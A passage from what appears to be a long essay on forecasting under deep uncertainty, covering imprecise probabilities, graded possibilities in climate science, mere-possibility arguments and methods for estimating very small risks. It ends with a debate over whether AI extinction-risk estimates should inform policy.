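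The statistician Peter Walley was not troubled that evidence cannot change the widest range of probabilities. He thought that range was a trivial model of complete ignorance, and that evidence could change slightly narrower ones. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that the widest range is never a legitimate state of belief. A third proposal changes the updating rule to discard probability functions that gave the evidence a very low probability, although nobody has yet worked out the details.

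Each reply is a problem for people who adopted ranges in order to believe only what their evidence supports. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* describes their view as requiring the range to include every credence compatible with the evidence. With no evidence, that means every credence, so someone who excludes those below 1 per cent needs a reason that did not come from the evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* sets out the resulting dilemma: a believer either cannot learn from new evidence or seems to abandon the principle.

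The choice of limits also affects how much evidence members need. A member who starts at 1 per cent needs between four and five results like those in the table to reach 50 per cent, while one who starts at one in a million needs about thirteen. Using a single prior requires the same kind of choice, but makes it harder to see. The philosopher Seamus Bradley compares the approaches on whether credences are coherent, respond to evidence and stay the same when someone redescribes the problem. He argues that some imprecise probabilities do better overall than precise ones, despite belief inertia.

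### How learning can widen a range

In the first row of the table, the first result widened the range from 40 percentage points to 50, and later results narrowed it again. A stranger effect, called dilation, widens a range whatever the result is.

The standard example comes from the philosopher Roger White. Take a statement X about which you know nothing. Someone who knows whether X is true writes "X" on one side of a fair coin and "not X" on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. Before the toss, you give heads a probability of exactly 50 per cent. The coin lands with "X" facing up.

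If X is true, you are looking at heads, and if X is false, you are looking at tails. Let p be a committee member's credence in X. The probability that the coin shows both heads and "X" is p/2, and the probability that it shows "X" at all is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, or 1/2. The probability of heads, given what you saw, is therefore

(p/2) ÷ (1/2) = p

A member with a credence of 0.9 in X now has a credence of 0.9 in heads, and a member with 0.1 in X now has 0.1 in heads. If your range for X was 0 to 1, your credence in heads has gone from exactly 0.5 to that same range. If "not X" had landed face up, each member's credence in heads would have become 1 minus its credence in X, and the range would have been just as wide.

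Technology forecasters can meet a milder version of this when they disagree about what an event means. Suppose two members of a committee both give cheap air capture a 50 per cent chance, and both give an oil company a 50 per cent chance of buying the leading firm. One thinks the company would invest heavily, and puts cheap capture at 70 per cent after a purchase and 30 per cent without one. The other thinks the company would bury the technology, and reverses the two figures. The committee's range is now a single point, 50 per cent, but next year, when the members learn whether the purchase happened, it will run from 30 to 70 per cent either way.

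White takes dilation as a sign that something is wrong with imprecise probability, because if you know what your range will be tomorrow whatever you learn, it seems you should adopt it today. Supporters reply that each member obeys Bayes' rule, and that its present credence equals the average of its possible future ones. The two wide ranges are also different states of belief, because the members that are high in one are low in the other. Two experts who disagreed about the oil company would split in the same way, without either making a mistake.

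This reply explains why the range widens, but the widening still causes problems. For someone with a single probability function, free information has positive expected value for decisions, and dilation undermines that result. The width of a range is also an unreliable measure of ignorance, since the committee's range is wider after the purchase even though it knows more. Giving up numerical ranges may not avoid the problem, because Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that a much broader class of theories permits similar losses of opinion.

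### When every prior is allowed

A problem like belief inertia arises in practice in climate forecasting. To estimate the chance of keeping warming below 2°C on a given path of emissions, analysts need a prior for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They can take several priors from published studies and report the range of results. Sceptics argue that published priors are a narrow selection, and that varying the priors systematically would widen the range to an uninformative 0 to 1.

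Suppose, for example, that the evidence is 20 times as likely if warming will stay below 2°C as if it will not. Published priors between 20 and 60 per cent then give posterior probabilities between 83 and 97 per cent. Adding a prior of 1 per cent lowers the bottom of that range to 17 per cent, and adding one of 0.01 per cent lowers it to 0.2 per cent.

If every prior is legitimate, the objection succeeds, but it is then the same problem as belief inertia, and the same replies apply. Walley would accept priors that are wide but not unlimited. Rinard would deny that anyone is completely ignorant about the climate, and physics and past temperatures give analysts grounds for rejecting some priors. The proposed change to the updating rule would remove priors that made the observed record very improbable. The sceptics still have to show that the extreme priors are legitimate.

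They have a stronger case where results are scarce. Analysts who disagree about climate sensitivity can test their priors against a long record of observations, but forecasters of a technology that does not yet exist may wait decades for evidence that favors one prior over another. Until then, the limits they place on the priors largely determine the range of probabilities, so forecasters should publish the limits and their reasons for them. Forecasters who cannot defend any limits can only list futures that nobody can rule out, without assigning them probabilities.

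## Sorting the futures that nobody can rule out

If a future counts as possible whenever it is consistent with what people know, then the less they know, the more futures they have to call possible. An engineer can see that most bridges sketched by amateurs would collapse, while someone with no training can rule out hardly any of them. Forecasters who try to picture a technology in 2080 are often closer to the untrained person.

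The philosopher Gregor Betz, who writes about climate forecasting, accepts this consequence and does not find the extra possibilities absurd. Ruling out a future means claiming knowledge that nobody may have. He prefers possibilities to probabilities partly because a range of probabilities becomes uninformative when the priors vary widely enough. He worries more about fields where people know a lot, because a forecaster there has to show that a future is consistent with all of that knowledge. Because climate models contain simplifications that scientists know to be false, Betz doubts that a model's output can establish a possibility by itself, as the philosopher Joel Katzav explains in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2023).

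Katzav (2025), in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, objects to treating everything that nobody can exclude as a possibility worth considering. He gives the example of a six-year-old who wonders whether the child next door has hacked the family's offline Minecraft game, improving the graphics at night and changing them back whenever anyone looks. Nothing the six-year-old knows about hacking excludes this, but it could not happen, and the six-year-old could invent many similar stories. A planner who took all such possibilities seriously would have too many to think about, and many of them could never come true.

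### Two rules for a range of scenarios

The disagreement affects which climate scenarios advisers present to governments. Under one rule, which Betz calls modal verificationism or modal inductivism, they include only futures that somebody has shown to be possible. Under the opposite rule, modal falsificationism, they include every future that nobody has refuted.

An adviser who follows the first rule will miss surprises, because these often come from things that nobody had studied closely enough to show that they could happen. Betz gives the ozone hole as an example in *Underdetermination, Model-ensembles and Surprises*. In 1985 scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, although the models of the time had predicted only a slow and modest decline. In *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (2009), Betz attributed the first rule to the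 Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and argued that the rule's faults disqualify it for scientific policy advice.

He considered the second rule sounder, but it also has limits. Any coherent future that someone describes stays in the range until someone else refutes it, which may take decades where little is known.

The standard for including a future can change a range a great deal. The IPCC judged in 2013 that, under high emissions, sea level would probably rise by between 0.52 and 0.98 metres by 2100. Katzav discusses a later study that used three published estimates of the maximum rise: 1.5, 2 and 5 metres. An adviser who included only rises shown to be possible might end the range near 1 metre, while one who included every rise that hadn't been ruled out might have to extend it to 5.

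### Verified, merely articulated and refuted

In *What's the worst case?*, Betz (2010) treats the choice between the rules as a dilemma that arises only because advisers sort futures into "possible" and "impossible". He recommends that they report how well each possibility has been established. A possibility is verified if someone has shown that it is consistent with background knowledge, refuted (Betz says "falsified") if someone has shown that it is inconsistent, and merely articulated if nobody has shown either. An unexcluded scenario, a described future that nobody has shown to conflict with background knowledge, can therefore be verified or merely articulated.

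Four statements about direct air capture show how the grades work:

| Statement | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plants will remove at least 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2040 | Verified | They removed about that much in 2024, and nothing prevents them from doing so again |
| No commercial plant will be running in 2040 | Verified | Companies can fail and governments can end subsidies |
| A plant will capture carbon dioxide for less than $100 a tonne before 2035 | Merely articulated | Nobody has shown that every step towards this cost is achievable in time, or that one is not |
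| A plant will turn ordinary air into pure carbon dioxide using 50 kilowatt-hours of work a tonne | Refuted | The laws of thermodynamics require more |

The last grade follows from a short calculation. The least work needed to separate one mole of a gas from a mixture is

R × T × ln(1/x)

where R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and x the gas's share of the mixture. Carbon dioxide makes up about 0.042 per cent of air, so at 25°C the minimum is about 19 kilojoules a mole. A tonne contains about 22,700 moles, which brings the total to roughly 120 kilowatt-hours. No new material can avoid this limit.

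The first two statements are both verified as possibilities, even though they can't both be true. Verifying a possibility shows only that it is consistent with what people know, whereas refuting one shows that it is false, provided that the background knowledge is correct. A higher grade also doesn't mean a higher probability. A forecaster might give the closure of every plant a 3 per cent chance and the $100 plant a 20 per cent chance, although only the closure is verified.

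New work can change a grade. A detailed design that used only proven components at known prices could verify that the $100 plant is possible. Better physics can also refute an alarming possibility. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz, 2016) cites a study that found scientists could robustly rule out the most extreme "runaway greenhouse" scenarios.

People have to describe a future before they can grade it, so the scheme also requires imagination. Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, suggests that in some fields computer simulations may be more useful for thinking up futures than for verifying them. A simulation built on false assumptions can still draw attention to a possibility such as an ozone hole, which scientists can then investigate by other means.

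### Katzav's test

Katzav thinks that Betz's standard for verifying a possibility would stall advice about the climate, because nobody can check a forecast against everything that people know. Data, theory and computing power all run out first. He also thinks that a mere failure to refute a forecast is too little. On his account, a statement is possible if

- nobody knows that it is false, and
- it fits what people know, at least approximately, about the basic way things are in its field.

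The "basic way things are" consists of the circumstances and the laws or mechanisms at work. To establish that an outcome is possible, a forecaster has to show that circumstances similar to the real ones could produce it through mechanisms similar to the real ones. A simplified model can be good enough for this if it captures those mechanisms.

Research on the next ice age illustrates the standard. In the 1970s and 1980s, nothing scientists knew ruled out the claim that carbon dioxide emissions would delay the ice age by, say, 50,000 years. But their models were too crude to support any particular figure, and Katzav thinks it would have been unwise to take one seriously. He argues that scientists accepted a delay as possible only when models that roughly represented the full structure of the climate system began to produce one.

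The $100 air-capture plant might pass Katzav's test before Betz's. Solar modules have got about 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling of capacity, so the mechanism is familiar. But at that rate air capture would need about eight doublings to reach $100, or about one a year before 2035, and the forecaster would still have to show that this type of industry can grow that fast.

Katzav calls a possibility that passes the test "full" and says planners should take it seriously. "Partial" possibilities run from those that nobody should take seriously, through those that deserve research but not action, to those whose status is unclear. In the formal theory he draws on, full possibilities have a value of 1, impossible ones 0 and partial ones something in between. The values do not add up as probabilities do:

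possibility of "A or B" = the larger of the possibility of A and the possibility of B

Splitting a future into ten detailed stories therefore cannot make it more possible. Several incompatible futures can each have a possibility of 1, and at least one must, so the totals of 158 per cent in Tetlock's scenario exercise would not be a mistake here.

The scheme also separates rare events from doubtful ones. Geologists know that huge volcanic eruptions happen but are infrequent, so one before 2100 is a full possibility with a low probability. An example of a doubtful event comes from Antarctica, where tall ice cliffs may collapse and expose further cliffs behind them if warming destroys the floating ice that holds back the glaciers. A 2016 simulation had Antarctica adding more than a metre to sea level by 2100, partly through such collapses. Katzav considers the evidence too limited and contradictory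 to show that such a large contribution could really happen. He thinks giving it a low probability would make this doubt look like knowledge that the event is rare.

### Too much fresh water

Katzav's case against probabilities relies on examples such as the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. The circulation has collapsed in the past. Around 2010, the most advanced climate models could simulate a collapse this century only when scientists added about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of the amount that caused an earlier collapse. This error was bound to affect the models' forecasts substantially, but neither theory nor data could show by how much.

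Forecasters often treat agreement between models as a rough guide to probability. Suppose 20 models all show the circulation surviving. Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance of collapse in the next model at 1/22, or about 5 per cent. But if all 20 share the same fault, they are closer to one model than to 20, and counting them as one raises the chance to 1/3. Neither figure measures how far the fault has distorted the results.

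Katzav thinks it would be irresponsible to rely on an assessment that left out a collapse, even if it were the only assessment. His approach includes a collapse among the full possibilities because past collapses are evidence of a real mechanism. He would then rank the full possibilities by how remote each one is. This ranking is unfinished, because the formal theory treats all full possibilities as equal and leaves the ranking to informal judgment. Katzav also says he has not shown his approach to be reliable.

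### Dethier's defence of probabilities

Dethier (2023), in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, objects that a model can be informative even if its assumptions are false. Astronomers can calculate how planets move by treating each one as a single point, even though this gets its density completely wrong. Climate models from as early as the 1970s predicted well how much greenhouse gases would warm the planet. A forecaster who treats such results as mere possibilities discards knowledge. Dethier accepts that advisers might report only possibilities at the end, just as scientists round a measurement, but rounding at every step of a calculation makes the answer less accurate.

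His best example looks backwards. To find out how much of past warming greenhouse gases caused, scientists use climate models to work out the pattern of temperature change that each cause would produce. They then look for the mixture that best fits the record:

observed change = sum of (size of each contribution × its pattern) + natural variability

If models can establish only possibilities, the contributions they help calculate are also only possibilities, and these studies could not show that people have actually warmed the planet.

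Dethier also argues that an approach without probabilities is weakest on extreme outcomes, where its supporters most want to use it. Suppose each model is an independent draw from the correct distribution. The chance that at least one of 14 models lands in the most extreme 5 per cent is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51

so a smaller set will more often than not contain no such result. Real sets of models have tended to cover the extremes less well than that. Someone who lists only the futures that the models produce will therefore omit the extremes, while a fitted probability distribution at least has tails.

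Katzav replies that he never rejected models simply for containing false assumptions. He objects that scientists usually cannot tell what a model's past successes imply for a new forecast, because the model itself is their main tool for finding out. Reproducing twentieth-century temperatures, for example, does not show that a model can simulate a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. Fitted tails do not help if every model has the same bias, because the real outcome then does not behave like another draw from the set of models. Katzav would cover the extremes by adding what scientists know about processes that the models leave out.

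Katzav replies to the argument about extremes but not to the one about past warming. Dethier defends probabilities in some cases and Katzav rejects them in most, so they disagree less than it may seem, and mainly about who has to justify an exception. For technology, the case for using probabilities can depend on whether a method has a record of errors. Farmer and Lafond could check thousands of past cost forecasts against what happened, which gives their probabilities some support, but nobody has a similar record for machines that do not exist.

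### Arguments from mere possibility

Debates about such machines often go straight from "this could happen" to "so we should stop" or "so we should go ahead". Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls this a mere possibility argument and examines it in debates about nanotechnology, the engineering of very small structures. Such an argument can be sound. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol and points it at his head for fun, "it could be loaded" is reason enough to stop him, even with no evidence that it is. But people can make such an argument against almost any action, since almost any action could set off a chain of events that ends in war.

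*Neuroethics for fantasyland or for the clinic* argues that imaginary brain technologies have distracted ethicists from problems that affect patients now. Writing about how moral values may change, Hopster wants to exclude possibilities with no serious chance of coming true, but finds that people have hardly worked out what makes a scenario plausible enough to keep.

Hansson offers two tests. The first is to look for an opposite effect of the same technology that is at least as plausible and important. The second is to check whether the predicted outcome, or one that matters as much, is just as plausible without the technology. In either case, an equally strong counterpart cancels the original argument but does not prove the reverse. Arguments that pass both tests need closer study, and Hansson suggests giving weight to three features: novelty, effects with no limit in space or time, and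 interference with complex systems that are in balance.

In one alarming scenario, armies attack with flying robots the size of insects. Hansson points out that the same robots could gather intelligence, and that rivals who know more about each other may be less likely to fight. This is debatable, but so is the assumption that better weapons make wars more likely or more destructive. Terrorists might use the robots, but they would also find it harder to hide from them. Hansson leaves the dispute open. Of the three features, the robots would have novelty, but an attack would have limited reach. A machine that copied itself in the wild would have all three, which is a reason to study it first, even while it remains merely articulated.

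In one reassuring scenario, nanotechnology makes it cheap to remove salt from seawater. This scenario does poorly on the second test, because biotechnology or some other method might achieve the same result. Unless someone can outline how nanotechnology would do it, the prospect is a reason to support research in general, not nanotechnology in particular. The three features do not strengthen the case, since desalination is an old technology and the effects of a plant are mostly local.

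Anyone can misuse the first test by inventing an opposite, good outcome for every warning. The two possibilities need similar support, so a merely articulated benefit should not cancel a verified danger. Betz considers arguments that pass or fail such tests weak and preliminary, and useful mostly for building better ones.

### How much to spend

Once planners have sorted the possibilities, they could protect against the worst one, as some methods for choosing without probabilities recommend, but their plan would then depend heavily on what they count as possible. A city planning for the largest rise in sea level would prepare for 1.5 metres or for 5, depending on which maximum it accepts. As Betz notes, Hansson has stressed that where planners draw the line between possible and impossible influences a decision as much as their choice of decision rule. Betz's grades replace that single line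 with several, and he acknowledges that this calls the standard decision rules into question.

Planners also cannot set a budget from a possibility's grade. Suppose a barrier costs $10 million and would prevent a flood that does $10 billion of damage. On expected cost alone, it is worth building if the chance of the flood is above one in 1,000. The flood could be a verified possibility whether its chance is one in ten or one in 100,000. Ranking it by remoteness helps planners decide whether to build the barrier only if the ranking reflects probability. If they judge the flood less remote than an eruption whose frequency they know, and mean that it is more likely, they have already put a lower limit on its probability.

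## Putting a number on an unlikely future

To decide about the $10 million flood barrier, a city needs to know whether the chance of the flood is above one in 1,000. It could look up how often such floods have happened, multiply the chances of the steps that would lead to one, or ask people for an estimate. Each method goes wrong in a different way when the probability is very small.

### Events that have never happened

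Suppose the city has 98 years of records with no such flood in them. The observed rate is zero, but nobody would conclude that the flood is impossible. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance for next year at 1/100, because it acts as though the record also held one more year with a flood and one more without. If an event has not happened in n years, the rule gives a chance of

m ÷ (n + m + 1)

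that it will happen at least once in the next m. Over a barrier's life of 50 years, that is 34 per cent.

The estimate comes entirely from the imaginary flood. If sediments showed that the city had gone 998 years without a flood, the chance over 50 years would fall to about 5 per cent, and it would fall below one in 1,000 only after about 50,000 flood-free years. Even for a city on top of a mountain, Laplace's rule cannot give a very small probability from a short record.

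When the record is very short, the unit of time matters too. Suppose a new type of reactor has run for one year without a serious accident. The rule gives a one in three chance of an accident in the second year if we count in years, and one in two if we count in days. For the city's 98 years of records, the choice of unit makes almost no difference.

Forecasters can sometimes use smaller events to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe that has no historical record. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the example of asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can infer how often large ones occur from the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency. They can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture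 worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can do the same for AI, where the unknowns are technical progress and governance. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that AI has caused too few deaths to reveal a trend, and that any trend would describe current systems, while people are worried about future ones.

### Multiplying the steps of a path

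The city's engineers could instead work out how the flood would happen. Suppose it needs a great storm, which has a 1/100 chance of arriving in the next 50 years, and needs both the pumps and the floodgate to fail when the storm comes. In ordinary weather the pumps are out of action one day in 50 and the gate one day in 20. Multiplying gives

1/100 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/100,000

and the barrier looks like a waste of money. But a great storm would often cut the power to both. If the pumps fail in one great storm out of five, and the gate fails half the time when the pumps do, the chance is

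1/100 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/1,000

The probability given to each step should assume that the earlier steps have already happened. The engineers used the everyday figures instead, which made the flood look 100 times less likely than it was. Earlier steps can also make later ones less likely, in which case multiplying the everyday figures would overstate the risk. For example, an early accident with a new technology may frighten governments into regulating it, which reduces the chance of a second accident.

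Even a correct product gives the probability of only one path. The river could also flood the city from behind, or the sea wall could crack. If five other paths each have a 1 in 2,000 chance, the total rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 3.5 in 1,000. Showing that one path to a catastrophe is improbable therefore sets a minimum for the catastrophe's probability, but no maximum. Leaving out a necessary step makes the estimate too high, because every further step lowers the product.

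Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps gives people with a conclusion in mind a good deal of freedom to reach it. A path of 20 steps has a total chance of 1.2 per cent if each step is given 80 per cent, which sounds generous. If the right figure for each step is 98 per cent, the total is 67 per cent.

Forecasters are also unsure of the probability of each step. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates estimated the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6 per cent on average, but thought such averages misleading when uncertainty about the steps spans several orders of magnitude. Bates preferred to report that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent.

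The two descriptions can differ, as when an outcome depends on three steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 per cent. If the steps are unrelated, there is a seven in eight chance that the probability of all three happening is about 8 per cent or less. The average probability is 12.5 per cent, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the case in which all three steps are likely. Anyone weighing costs against risks needs the average because it takes account of that case, which is the one to worry about. If a single unknown fact makes all three steps likely or all three unlikely, the average rises to 36.5 per cent.

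How forecasters combine different people's estimates matters for the same reason. The ordinary mean of 0.1 and 10 per cent is about 5 per cent, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1 per cent. If the two estimates are equally likely to be right, the ordinary mean is the correct probability. The geometric mean makes more sense if both are noisy readings of one underlying figure, as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. In the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, a reader thought Bates was far too confident in the geometric mean, and Bates accepted that there was a reasonable argument for the ordinary mean.

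### Asking for a number

Forecasters can state a probability without calculating it. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates for comparison with its 2022 tournament. When it asked for percentages, their median answers were a 5 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2 per cent chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, then asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X". This time the medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

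The first answer for extinction, 5 per cent, is 750,000 times the second, one in 15 million, and neither looks like a considered belief. The first would make the end of humanity 15,000 times as likely as a given person's death by lightning. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites a one-in-a-billion chance of a large asteroid impact each year, which comes to roughly one in 15 million over the same period. The second answer therefore includes no additional risk from wars, pandemics or AI.

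The follow-up both changed the format and supplied examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write "1 per cent" because it is the smallest whole number above zero. Superforecasters regularly work with probabilities and many experts already had a figure in mind, so the format may affect both groups less. But an effect a hundredth as large would still change their estimates by a factor of 7,500, and the tournament did not compare the two formats in either group.

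Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, conceded in an interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The institute listed better methods for eliciting such forecasts among its research plans in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

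Using words instead of numbers would probably make matters worse. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes a study of geopolitical forecasts in which replacing numbers with verbal phrases, or with a few broad categories, made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. Jeffrey Friedman, one of the researchers, said that precise numbers helped especially on very rare events. However, a geopolitical tournament can only test events common enough to happen occasionally among its questions, and a one-in-15-million event is far too rare for that.

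### When the argument may be wrong

Some very small probabilities come from detailed calculations by careful scientists. Ord and colleagues point out that these give the chance of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates a risk at one in a billion. Its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the risk is one in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, while the possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about 1,000 times the report's estimate. If that estimate had been 10 per cent, the same doubts would have barely changed it.

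The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospitals get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, and roughly 11 per cent of statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. These figures are rough guides at best, since most of the statistical errors were slips in rounding or copying, which need not change a conclusion.

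An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software gave results in imperial units and another read them as metric.

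The hardest figure to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed, and the result depends on it heavily. With the other two figures unchanged:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Physicists calculated that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine in New York that smashes atomic nuclei together, had less than a two in a billion chance per year of producing a particle that would destroy the Earth. The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would make a flaw 0.3 per cent likely. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions, but people could only find themselves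 on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk at no more than one in a trillion per year, which was below the original limit.

The Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva, raised fears that it would create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With a calculated risk that small, only the second term of the formula matters. Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that people would accept 1,000 expected deaths. The disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, so its probability would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the probability of disaster if it is flawed would have to be below 0.15 per cent.

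They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without an argument, but a higher figure needs an argument too, and the formula provides neither. A defender of the collider could count earlier experiments that alarmed people and did no harm, but by Laplace's rule it would take more than 660 of them to bring the estimate below 0.15 per cent. The defender would do better to explain why the collider would not be dangerous even if the safety argument failed in one of the known ways.

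A second, independent argument also helps. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three. According to several theories, any black hole would decay at once. If one did not, it would probably keep its electric charge, and natural collisions would already have produced black holes just as dangerous. If that argument also failed, the survival of very dense stars shows that a black hole would consume the Earth too slowly to matter. Three unrelated arguments that each had a one in 1,000 chance of failing would all fail one time in a billion. But these three share some physics, and one mistake in it could defeat several of them, as the power cut disabled both the pumps and the gate.

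Ord and colleagues apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and people should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate rises to about one in 10 million. They also consider whether the formula forbids dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this is safe. Their answer resembles Hansson's test for mere possibilities. Since there is no known way for dropping the pencil to end the world, holding on to it seems just as likely to do so.

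### What a track record can show

People should have expected the Large Hadron Collider to run for years without a catastrophe, as it has, whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion. Rival forecasts of a rare event nearly always lead people to expect the same outcome, so each result gives little evidence about which forecast is more accurate.

Suppose one forecaster gives 1 per cent to each of a long series of events, another gives 0.1 per cent, and the second is right. Each event that fails to happen multiplies the odds in the second forecaster's favour by 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009. Each event that does happen divides them by 10, which undoes about 250 quiet results. The average gain per question, in the logarithm of the odds, is

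0.999 × ln(0.999 ÷ 0.99) + 0.001 × ln(0.001 ÷ 0.01) = 0.0067

Going from even odds to 20 to 1 raises the logarithm of the odds by ln 20, or about 3, which takes about 450 independent questions on average. Telling one in a million from one in 100,000 takes about 450,000 questions. The 2022 tournament had settled 38 questions by mid-2025, too few for either comparison.

Narayanan and Kapoor are far more pessimistic. They imagine two forecasters who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities, but the second never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. A judge would need about 100 million forecasts from each under the log score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the first score better. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating very small risks is "empirically undetectable".

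Those totals are so large partly because of how the judge keeps score. The two forecasters differ on only one question in 100, and luck on the other 99 hides the difference. A judge could instead look only at the second forecaster's 1 per cent forecasts and notice that the events happen about half as often as forecast. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 this way takes about 1,900 such forecasts, or 190,000 questions in all. That is still more than anyone will answer, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right in practice about ordinary tournaments. A tournament of only rare events could need far fewer questions.

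Skill at forecasting one kind of event may not carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would not change their minds about aliens if someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. They consider human extinction from AI about as far removed as an alien landing from anything forecasters have been tested on.

They also suspect that scoring rules encourage high estimates, because the log score is infinitely bad for a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of an event is equally likely to be one in a million or 2 per cent. The forecaster should expect the best score from reporting the average, about 1 per cent. That is much closer to the high end, but it is also the forecaster's correct probability for the event, so the rule has not caused exaggeration.

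### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction from AI, though not to making such forecasts as an academic exercise. There are no similar past events to count, and nobody has a theory for calculating the risk from AI as physics allows for asteroids. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and in the 2022 tournament the estimates of a fairly worried expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100. When a government restricts what people may do, such as releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, it owes them a justification that does not depend on a controversial belief they could reasonably reject.

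Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. There are also reasons the estimates might be too low, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave those aside because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, for which forecasters can build a track record.

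*Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper on risk assessment, argues that contested probabilities drawn from expert opinion are normal in risk management, and that people have to work with them whenever doing nothing is one of the choices. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Like people assessing the risks of AI, those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on.

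A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that the same uncertainty applies to the essay's own prediction that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, since this is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. The reader also asked why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger defends forecasts on different grounds. He says that people who argue about AI policy already make assumptions about whether the risk is large enough to matter, and that published estimates make those assumptions explicit. He concedes that officials find it hard to rely on an unexplained number from a crowd, and easier to rely on analysts who describe the mechanisms.

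In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, responds that probabilities can be used alongside scenarios and that they make people accountable, because others can see who predicts AI progress well. This is a good defence of milestone forecasts, which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept, but a weaker defence of extinction forecasts, which nobody will be able to check.

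The replies show that a government that ignores the estimates is still making a judgment about the risk. A city that doesn't build the barrier acts as if it thought the chance of the flood was below one in 1,000. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly about who owes whom an explanation, and a better forecast would not settle that. A person can think extinction from AI is fairly likely and still agree that a government needs more than a survey median before it bans something.

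Policymakers need to know how much a policy would lower the risk of extinction, and another reader pointed out that they could not learn this from a single probability, even if everyone agreed on it. The chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity may be low partly because people would try to deflect it, so a low figure would not justify cancelling the deflection programme. Forecasters can estimate the asteroid risk without any human response, but they have no such baseline for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable as a normal part of building a product.

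### Separating the story from the price

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, which is that many of the harms AI might cause have not yet been identified. It proposes that one team write detailed stories of catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat.

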